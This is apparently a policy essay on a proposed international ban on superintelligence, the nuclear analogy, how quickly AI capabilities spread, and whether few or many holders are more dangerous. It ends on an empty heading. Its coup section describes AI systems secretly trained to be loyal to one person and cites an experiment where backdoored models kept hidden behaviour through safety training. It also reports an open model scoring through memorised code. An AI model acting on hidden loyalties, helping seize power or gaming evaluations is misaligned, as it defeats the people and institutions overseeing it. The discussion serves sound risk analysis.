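| Task | Who would do it | What the United States or China could block |
|---|---|---|
| Approving training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site and both in writing | Any such run in any member country |
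| Tracking chips | National authorities and the technical body, which would pass all its information to the United States and China | Any rule the technical body makes |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | A team acceptable to both the accuser and the accused, once the council agrees | An inspection of its own territory |
| Judging violations | The council | A finding against itself |
| Imposing sanctions | Member states, at the council's request | A request for sanctions against itself |
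| Using sabotage or force | Any member with credible evidence of a serious violation | Nothing beforehand, but later a finding that it had acted wrongly |

Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a medium-sized model. It must hand over its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both inspectors. If Brazil suspects that China is hiding a data centre, it can complain, and China must reply within five days. Brazil can then ask the council for an inspection, which China can veto. Baruch's objection to the veto applies here too.

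Scher and colleagues accept the inequality because they think no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The council could later admit other states but would not be required to.

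Fear of each other would restrain the two powers. Each would run its own intelligence effort, and the treaty permits cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to threaten sabotage even without a treaty, and this clause would give the threat a legal basis. Every member would have the same right to use force, but few could use it against China or the United States. Members could also attack countries that never signed. Members would have little power to revoke their own consent. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

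Other countries are poorly placed to take over enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that none of the safety institutes it covers, including those of Britain, Japan and South Korea, has enforcement powers. It concludes that national practice in these jurisdictions largely cannot serve as the basis for a binding agreement on forbidden uses of AI. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could withhold chips. This gives them leverage, but neither could force its way into a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

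The two necessary enforcers, the United States and China, also seem unwilling. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that, in response to Amodei's first proposal, President Trump refused to slow down and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given Chinese officials some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and still supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

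The two governments have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors into their data centres. Rivals have accepted inspections before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union examined each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty. The treaty outlived the Soviet Union, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence that the leading developers ignored would likewise restrain only countries that were not about to build it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that prohibition alone may drive development underground or abroad.

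Amodei's slower pace has a similar gap on a smaller scale. Outside evaluators can find and report a problem, but as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, they cannot stop anything. Each company can slow only its own work.

### The power to prevent

Defenders of a ban can reply that the power to prevent something is narrower than the power to use it. The five nuclear powers can destroy cities, but a council that enforced a ban on superintelligence would have no superintelligence with which to rule anyone, and its members would have to obey the limits they imposed. Under the draft treaty, states may use force only to stop the development or deployment of superintelligence, not to seize territory or change a government, and they must publicly state what would make them stop using force.

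Scher and colleagues write that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. Two governments that can forbid the technology are less dangerous than one company that can use it, provided the governments don't build it themselves.

But the power to prevent would be broad, because the council would decide what counts as dangerous research, which large clusters of chips could operate, and which projects deserved exemptions. A country that offended both members might wait years for approval of a medical AI project. The public statements and later reviews would discourage such abuse, but the council itself would conduct the reviews. By Pettit's standard, the two powers would dominate other countries in this field even if they behaved well, because those countries would have no effective way to challenge them.

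The enforcers would also remain able to build the technology themselves. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so those countries would have more trained researchers than anyone else, and probably more chips. They could agree to end the ban whenever it suited them and become the first holders, and the ban would have kept everyone else from catching up until then.

So the reply reduces the problem of control by a few without removing it. The treaty could reduce it further by giving more states votes on the council, letting an independent court judge violations, and requiring approval from outside the council to lift the ban. Each change would make the treaty more legitimate but would probably make the strongest states less willing to sign, as with MacAskill's AGI project.

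### What would count as agreement

Even willing enforcers would need to know when the public had agreed. The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in" or specify whom to ask. Its signatures are evidence of serious opposition, but they come from about one person in 112,000. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers also have a poll in which 64 percent agreed with them, but the respondents were not making a binding decision.

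Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In that field, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes that society should not consent to an option that only a few voters accept. The support required depends on the application. Consent to each option must also be defensible on its own, whatever else society accepts at the same time. For superintelligence, this would mean that the public could approve a particular project with particular safeguards without approving every later project.

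Who votes matters as much as the threshold. If 51 percent of people in every country said yes, nearly half of humanity would face a risk it had refused, and Scharpf's doubts about outvoting people who share no common identity would fully apply. Requiring near-unanimity, however, would let a small minority keep a beneficial technology from everyone else forever.

Authoritarian countries make public agreement harder to establish. If the rules required a free vote in every country, any government that refused to hold one could keep the ban in place. If they accepted a government's word for what its people wanted, a handful of rulers could consent on behalf of more than a billion people. A compromise could require free votes where possible and the agreement of governments elsewhere, but people in those other countries would still not have been asked. Children and future generations, who have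 the most at stake, could not vote under any of these rules.

Because of these problems, somebody must choose a definition of public agreement before anyone can apply it, and that choice could determine the result. Public agreement still has meaning as a requirement, since a developer that has asked nobody falls short under any reasonable definition.

### The cost of waiting

The argument from consent can also be used against a ban. A halt would take work from researchers and restrict what companies could do with their property, and it could delay treatments for people who are ill. Nobody has asked for their consent either. If building and banning both required everyone's consent, neither would be allowed, but the world has to do one or the other.

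Supporters of a ban argue that "don't build" should be the default because building superintelligence exposes people who had no part in it to a new danger, while a ban mostly restrains those who would create that danger. They also argue that governments can repeal a ban if it turns out to be a mistake, but a superintelligence built by mistake might be permanent.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because some of the harm from delay is permanent too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, repealing the ban would come too late for many patients.

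Suppose each year of delay causes 6 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's annual total. If the ban lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, which would outweigh about 13 years of delay. A reduction of a tenth of a point would outweigh about 16 months. If the ban held back careful developers while a reckless one continued in secret, it might raise the risk, and then even a short delay would do harm.

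The treaty would reduce these losses by leaving today's models in use and allowing exemptions for medical technology. The world would still lose whatever only more powerful, general AI could have provided, and nobody knows how much that is. Amodei expects it to be enormous. He also thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, so a long wait doesn't seem worth it to him. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone will solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and they think even a five-year halt might be too short.

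A favourable calculation would not mean that the patients who died waiting had consented. The argument from consent therefore supports a temporary halt, during which the public is asked, better than an indefinite one. The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years, which all members may attend, but they could only make recommendations, which the council could ignore.

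## How long a capability can be kept among a few

The arguments for banning superintelligence, for limiting control of it to a few governments, and for distributing it widely all depend on how long holders can keep a capability from others who want it. A ban fails if somebody builds superintelligence anyway. Control by a few governments, or by an institution they jointly own, fails once outsiders get the technology, which supporters of wide distribution often say will happen soon whatever governments do. Holders have kept nuclear weapons from others for decades in most cases, while AI capabilities have so far spread within months.

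### What makes a capability scarce and what spreads it

A capability stays scarce longest when it depends on physical things. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent of the isotope that a bomb needs, and concentrating it takes an industrial plant. AI needs advanced chips, and very few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. China also struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips use. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimates that America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

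Money widens the difference. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI.

Know-how and secrecy give weaker protection. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. Theft can be quicker, because whoever copies a model's file has the finished product. Costs also fall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best AI from a year or less earlier.

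AI also spreads by *distillation*, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's parameters, so guarding the file that contains them doesn't prevent distillation. A company that sells access to its best model also gives its customers material for copying it.

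### The nuclear record

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought it might last as long as 20 years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviets only a year or two, because their engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors.

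After that the weapons spread more slowly than people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were probably seven: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, India, which had tested a device in 1974, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Kennedy was warning of what would happen if diplomacy failed, so the shortfall is not simply a forecasting error.

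Know-how explains little of the difference in how long capabilities stay among a few. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore hired young physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets, and asked them to design a nuclear bomb. By 1967 they had a credible design based on published sources.

The scarcity of fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb, explains more. The plants that make it take years to build and are hard to hide. This stops terrorists and most poor states, and it gives other governments time to react. But scarcity does not explain why so many rich countries have no bomb. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about a thousand bombs at 8 kilograms each. Sweden began a weapons programme and abandoned it. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection,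 to stop theirs. In these cases alliances, pressure and the non-proliferation bargain mattered more than a shortage of material.

Nobody can say exactly how much material and policy each contributed, because each made the other more effective. Slow production gave diplomats years to act, and diplomacy reduced the number of governments that tried. Both were weaker against a government determined to have the bomb. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Soviet Union took only four years to end the American monopoly, but most countries still have no bomb after some eighty years.

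### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the lag in AI measure how long ago the best models performed as well as a follower's model does now. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better.

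The length of the lag depends on how "clearly" is defined. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, the researchers resampled the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they instead required its estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, with five attempts at each. On these, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In longer tests, models had to attack a simulated company network in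 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On those, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities and, overall, matched GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The models that caught up were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's prices. A thief or spy agency that gets an old capability late can therefore use it on many more targets for the same money.

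Comparisons between countries give a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so comparisons between countries and between open and closed models now largely describe the same companies. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that the general gap might grow to nine months, but it gives no source for that figure.

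### Why the lag in a dangerous capability may be different

How far China appears to lag in AI depends on the test. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had strong general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that British and American government testers nevertheless found it far behind at writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack.

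Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in August. In Anthropic's tests, it produced complete exploits for the Chrome browser's code in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On that benchmark the lag was only about four months. Epoch's broader cyber index gives a longer lag, which is a useful check because Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours restricting dangerous models.

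Scores can also overstate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same problem in closed models, so this casts more doubt on the scores than on the gap between open and closed models. GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, which memorised code would not fully explain and which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

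Other errors make the lag look too short. Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also sometimes keep their strongest models unreleased, and then the true leader is further ahead than any public score shows. Two other errors could make the gap look too large. The post notes that outside hosting companies may run open models badly, which would make private tests exaggerate the gap. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

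None of these estimates is a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. If the leader has just made an unusually large advance, the second period may be longer than the first. AISI gives the same warning about the jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

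The important date for safety is when the first uncontrolled model crosses a dangerous threshold. An average score across mathematics, coding and general knowledge may put that date months too early or too late. A cyber score may also get it wrong, because an attacker has to find a flaw as well as exploit it, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that most cyber benchmarks mainly test exploitation. Cyber results also don't show how soon an open model could help someone make a pathogen.

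### Slowing the followers down

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. On that basis alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind, but 80,000 Hours reports a gap of six and a half months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap and has the same effect as having four times as many chips. These estimates are consistent if each doubling of computing power saves about the same amount of time, because a factor of 16 is four doublings and a factor of four is two.

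Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's design. American companies now try to detect and block accounts that collect answers in bulk, and they hide more of their models' reasoning. A developer blocked by one company may just switch to another's models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had turned to models from Google and Meta, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

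Chinese companies also rent chips they cannot legally import. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their company had rented about 300 servers there, and they planned to use them to train a model and then fly home with it.

A US Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together. Chips already installed can fall under the rule if their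 owner starts renting them to such a company.

The rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so on paper a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a front company. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

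The limit still allows a good deal of training. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, 750 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two weeks. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A cluster just under the limit could perform that many in about three months, so the rule mainly obstructs larger training runs.

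Unnamed sources told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later. They said Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027, and that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. The longer delays are predictions. The computing rule came too late to explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule. One source attributed that delay partly to better defences against distillation.

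Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the American broadcaster VOA that those defences would first affect the refinement of existing models, while limits on computing power would do more to hinder the large training runs behind new flagship models. He expects the gap to widen in the near term, though Chinese developers that learn to train on Huawei's chips would become harder to restrict.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. But a company that relies on copying a leader's answers might take longer with less help from distillation, and once it caught up, it would have nothing better to copy. This makes a short American pause less risky than the present lag suggests, though China could still go further with its own research.

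### What a few months are worth

A lead over potential attackers is useful only if defenders use it. Suppose only trusted defenders have a new model that reveals many software flaws, and they repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. After *t* months, the share still unrepaired is (1/2)<sup>*t*/2</sup>. If others catch up after four months, 25 percent of the flaws remain, compared with about 4 percent after nine months. The table also includes a slower repair rate and two other leads. All the figures are illustrative.

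| Lead | Still open if half are repaired every two months | Still open if half are repaired every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 63% |
| 6.5 months | 11% | 47% |
| 9 months | 4% | 35% |
| 13 months | 1% | 22% |

Fixing flaws slowly for nine months leaves more of them open than fixing them quickly for four. A government that wants the benefit of a longer lead may therefore gain more by paying for technicians in hospitals and water companies than by delaying a rival for another few months.

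Two months is close to the figure in Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, once a correction was available. But about 8 percent were still open after a year, whereas a steady halving every 55 days would have left 1 percent. Organisations make the easy repairs first and may never repair some old machines. The 55 days also exclude the time needed to write the correction, and organisations are likely to treat flaws that nobody has yet attacked as less urgent.

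Fixing a flaw can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits after Mozilla published the corrected code but before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker may learn of a flaw from its fix without a model good enough to discover it. The two-month example optimistically assumes that unrepaired flaws stay secret until the lead runs out.

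### Temporary custody and lasting exclusion

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody can now limit powerful offensive capabilities to well-meaning users. This may be right over a year or two, but AISI regards the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Halving the number of unfixed flaws once or twice in that time would be worthwhile.

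A lead of four to nine months therefore supports temporary custody for a stated purpose. A company that restricts a model to give defenders time should say which systems they are repairing and when it expects to review the restriction. If most repairs are finished, the reason for the restriction is largely gone. If hardly any have begun, outsiders may fairly suspect that the company is protecting its sales. Once a comparable model is free to download, the restriction gives little protection from that capability but still keeps honest users from a better tool.

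Air filters and other defences against a designed virus would take years to install, so a six-month lead on a model that could help design such a virus would achieve little by itself. The holder would need to keep others from getting a similar model for years, and AI requires nothing as scarce as fissile material, which is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon.

Governments would have to keep tightening the rules to maintain the same level of control. If training efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, 750 chips will do in two years what takes 6,750 now. The limit on rented chips would have to keep falling, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary research.

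Much of the burden would fall on people outside the countries that make the rules. A data-centre owner in Malaysia must already investigate its customers to get an American licence, though it has no vote in the United States. It might reasonably accept this for half a year while defenders repair hospital software. To ask the same for twenty years, the holders would need to show that the danger persists and that no feasible defence would let them lift the restrictions.

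## Whether many holders or few are the greater danger

The longer a few holders keep a capability, the longer everyone else must rely on them not to abuse it. Arguments for restriction mostly concern misuse by one of many possible holders, such as a terrorist or a careless laboratory. But when only a few hold the technology, one of them could use it to seize power over everyone else, and restrictions that make misuse less likely may make such a seizure easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated power nor wide access is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration must explain why the usual ways of correcting abuse would fail.

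### Why rulers need other people

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his villa in Crimea and announced that they were in charge. They included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB, and they cut Gorbachev off from the system for authorising a nuclear launch. But officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

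*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove a check on rulers, who have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. Either group can refuse, but a leader whose AI systems could do all this work would no longer need their cooperation.

In AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so most try to end up on the winning side. The plotters mainly need to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They might capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects in public, the rest of the army concludes that resistance is hopeless. A tenth of the army may therefore be enough to carry out a coup, even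 if most of the others would prefer the old government.

An elected leader can also take power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can stop him. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades. He thinks established democracies are well protected against military coups but less protected against gradual takeovers, which he expects AI to make easier.

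The danger is greatest if AI systems are loyal to one leader. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president would find it very hard to use them in a coup. Davidson says it might be legal under current law to program military robots simply to obey the president.

A developer might also secretly train a model to serve one person, then sell it to ministries and armed forces that don't know where its loyalty lies. Davidson thinks 10 percent of military systems being secretly loyal could be enough to seize power, if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they encountered a secret trigger, and the hidden behaviour survived safety training. The experiment showed that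 developers can plant hidden behaviour, but not that a model could stay loyal to a secret master through years of varied work without anyone noticing.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than their opponents'. They could use it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons, while courts, journalists and rival politicians had only weaker tools.

A seizure of power would be worse if nobody could reverse it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list what has ended or limited bad governments in the past, including rebellion by the ruler's inner circle, the public's power to withhold its labour, competition from other countries, and the ruler's death. People whose work nobody needs can achieve little by striking, and an AI trained on a ruler's values could go on enforcing them after he dies. This is the best available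 explanation of why correction would fail, but it is a prediction, since no government has yet tried to rule without human officials.

### Safeguards against a coup, and doubts about the scenario

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to publish rules for their models' behavior, including a rule against helping with coups, and to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. 80,000 Hours, whose account is largely based on their report, also recommends monitoring how AI companies use models internally. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions that follow any instruction, and few people should have access to them. Military AI should need approval from several independent people before doing anything extreme. If a president ordered armed drones to surround the legislature, for example, the drones would not move until the other approvers agreed.

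The remaining safeguard is to share powerful capabilities among several groups, so that no faction has them alone. 80,000 Hours warns that each group that receives a capability might misuse it or let someone steal it.

The scenario is less likely, at least in the near future, for two reasons. AI would have to replace soldiers and police officers as well as office workers, which would take large numbers of reliable robots. Manufacturing them would take years, and other people would have time to notice. Exclusive access may also be brief, because open-weight models now follow the leading ones within months. But a coup can succeed in days, so even a short lead could be dangerous, especially in a country that had already automated its army.

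An AI that obeys the law gives limited protection against a leader who changes the law. In Venezuela, much of the damage came through appointments and legislation that a law-abiding AI would have accepted. But if AI systems could reject laws they considered undemocratic, their developers would gain a kind of veto over elected governments. Requiring several people to approve extreme actions partly avoids this problem, because the decision stays with people who can refuse.

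Making AI controllable can also conflict with preventing a coup. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for aligning AI with its developers' intentions raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because whoever controls the system can use them to give it harmful goals. The size of the increase depends on the technique and on who has access. Someone who steals a model's parameters is in much the same position as its designers. An unreliable AI would be of little use to someone attempting a coup, so making AI reliable without limiting who gives it orders could make a coup easier.

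### A simple model of both risks

Suppose that each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe through misuse in a given year, and that a lone holder has a chance *q* of seizing power. Suppose also that more holders are better able to check one another, so that the chance of a seizure falls to *q*/*n*. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk is the misuse risk from the earlier formula plus the risk of seizure:

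*R*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *q*/*n*

With *p* at 0.1 percent and *q* at 10 percent, the total risk is about 10 percent for one holder, 2 percent for ten and 9.6 percent for a hundred. The risk is high with a lone holder because nobody can stop it, and it rises again with a hundred because any one of them may do something terrible.

The best number of holders lies in between. When the misuse risk is small, it is roughly *np*, so each new holder adds about *p*. Each new holder also reduces the risk of seizure by about *q*/*n*<sup>2</sup>. The total risk is lowest when the increase equals the reduction, at *n* equal to the square root of *q*/*p*. Here that is the square root of 100, or ten. If seizure is *h* times as bad as misuse, the best number is the square root of *hq*/*p*.

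The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 1 holder | 10 holders | 100 holders | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1%, *q* = 10%, equal harm | 10.1% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 10 |
| Misuse more likely: *p* = 1% | 11% | 10.6% | 63.5% | 3 |
| Misuse less likely: *p* = 0.01% | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 32 |
| Seizure more likely: *q* = 40% | 40.1% | 5.0% | 9.9% | 20 |
| Seizure less likely: *q* = 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 3 |
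| Seizure ten times as harmful | 100.1% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 32 |
| Misuse ten times as harmful | 11% | 11.0% | 95.3% | 3 |

In the last two rows the percentages measure expected harm, with 100 percent equal to one certain occurrence of the less harmful catastrophe.

Because the formula takes a square root, a large error in the inputs causes a smaller error in the answer. If misuse is 100 times more likely than someone thought, the best number of holders falls by a factor of ten. Under the original assumptions, any number from 5 to 20 gives a total of 2.5 percent or less. On these figures, avoiding both a monopoly and a free-for-all matters more than finding exactly the right number.

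The inputs and the rule that seizure risk falls as *q*/*n* are all invented. A second strong holder might remove most of the seizure risk and a tenth hardly any. The model also leaves out collusion. If ten holders formed two blocs, the risk of seizure would be 5 percent, the same as with two holders, and the total risk would rise from 2 to about 6 percent.

Racing would favor having fewer holders. Suppose each additional rival makes all the holders hurry, adding 0.1 percentage points to each one's yearly risk of misuse. Ten holders would then each have a 1 percent risk instead of 0.1 percent, and the best number of holders would fall from ten to four.

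In the model, a seizure of power is something one holder does to the whole world, and spreading the technology is supposed to reduce that risk. But a government that receives the technology could also use it against its own citizens, so adding holders might protect countries from one another while putting more of them at risk of a coup at home. Outsiders might also attempt a coup if the technology were widely available. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider plotters who hack into autonomous weapons, and more people could try that if good hacking tools were easy to get.

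The model also leaves out legitimacy. It would give the same result for ten elected governments that answered to an international court as for ten companies that answered to nobody, if they were equally dangerous.

### What experts expect

Expert opinion does not settle which danger is greater. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the specialists estimated a 21 percent chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks between 2025 and 2030, and an 18 percent chance of one from centralisation of power. The uncertainty ranges, about 15 to 28 percent and 12 to 25 percent, mostly overlap. With practical precautions, the estimates fell to 12 and 11 percent.

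The survey's figures are averages of personal judgements, and they use a broad definition of catastrophe that includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths, or damage to democracy on a civilisational scale. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. The survey's figures also describe the whole world with its current holders, so we cannot take *p* or *q* from them. They do suggest that a policy which considered only one of the two dangers would ignore a danger that many specialists take about as seriously as the other.

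### Nuclear accidents and false alarms

Nuclear weapons provide a longer record of how holders behave. In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. An engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours.

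Warning systems have failed too. In November 1979 data from a training exercise appeared on live American screens as a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five approaching American missiles. It had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more missiles and reported a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile launched from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached them.

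None of these holders wanted an accidental nuclear war, and all had spent heavily to prevent one. Equipment still broke, messages still got lost, and crews still loaded the wrong missile. In several of these cases, people prevented the worst outcome by questioning a machine's output, which is another reason to be careful about replacing soldiers with AI.

No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or without authority. The nuclear states have held the weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of such an explosion, the probability of having none in that time would be about 61 percent. With a 0.6 percent chance, it would be about 5 percent. The clean record therefore makes a risk much above 0.6 percent unlikely, but it is too short to tell whether the risk is 0.1 percent or nearly zero. In the model, with *q* still at 10 percent, a risk of 0.6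 percent would reduce the best number of holders to four.

That calculation treats all arsenals and decades alike, although a state with thousands of weapons on alert has more opportunities for an accident than one with a few dozen in storage. The record of accidents is also mostly American, because other nuclear states have published much less, so a state with few known accidents may just be more secretive.

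Hardly any comparable evidence exists about seizure of power. The United States, the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, did so when no other country had them, which supports the worry about a lone holder. But it then kept its monopoly for four years without trying to impose its rule on the world. Its early arsenal was very small, and holding territory would still have required millions of soldiers. A sole holder of superintelligence might not have either limitation.

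### What the 2026 incidents show

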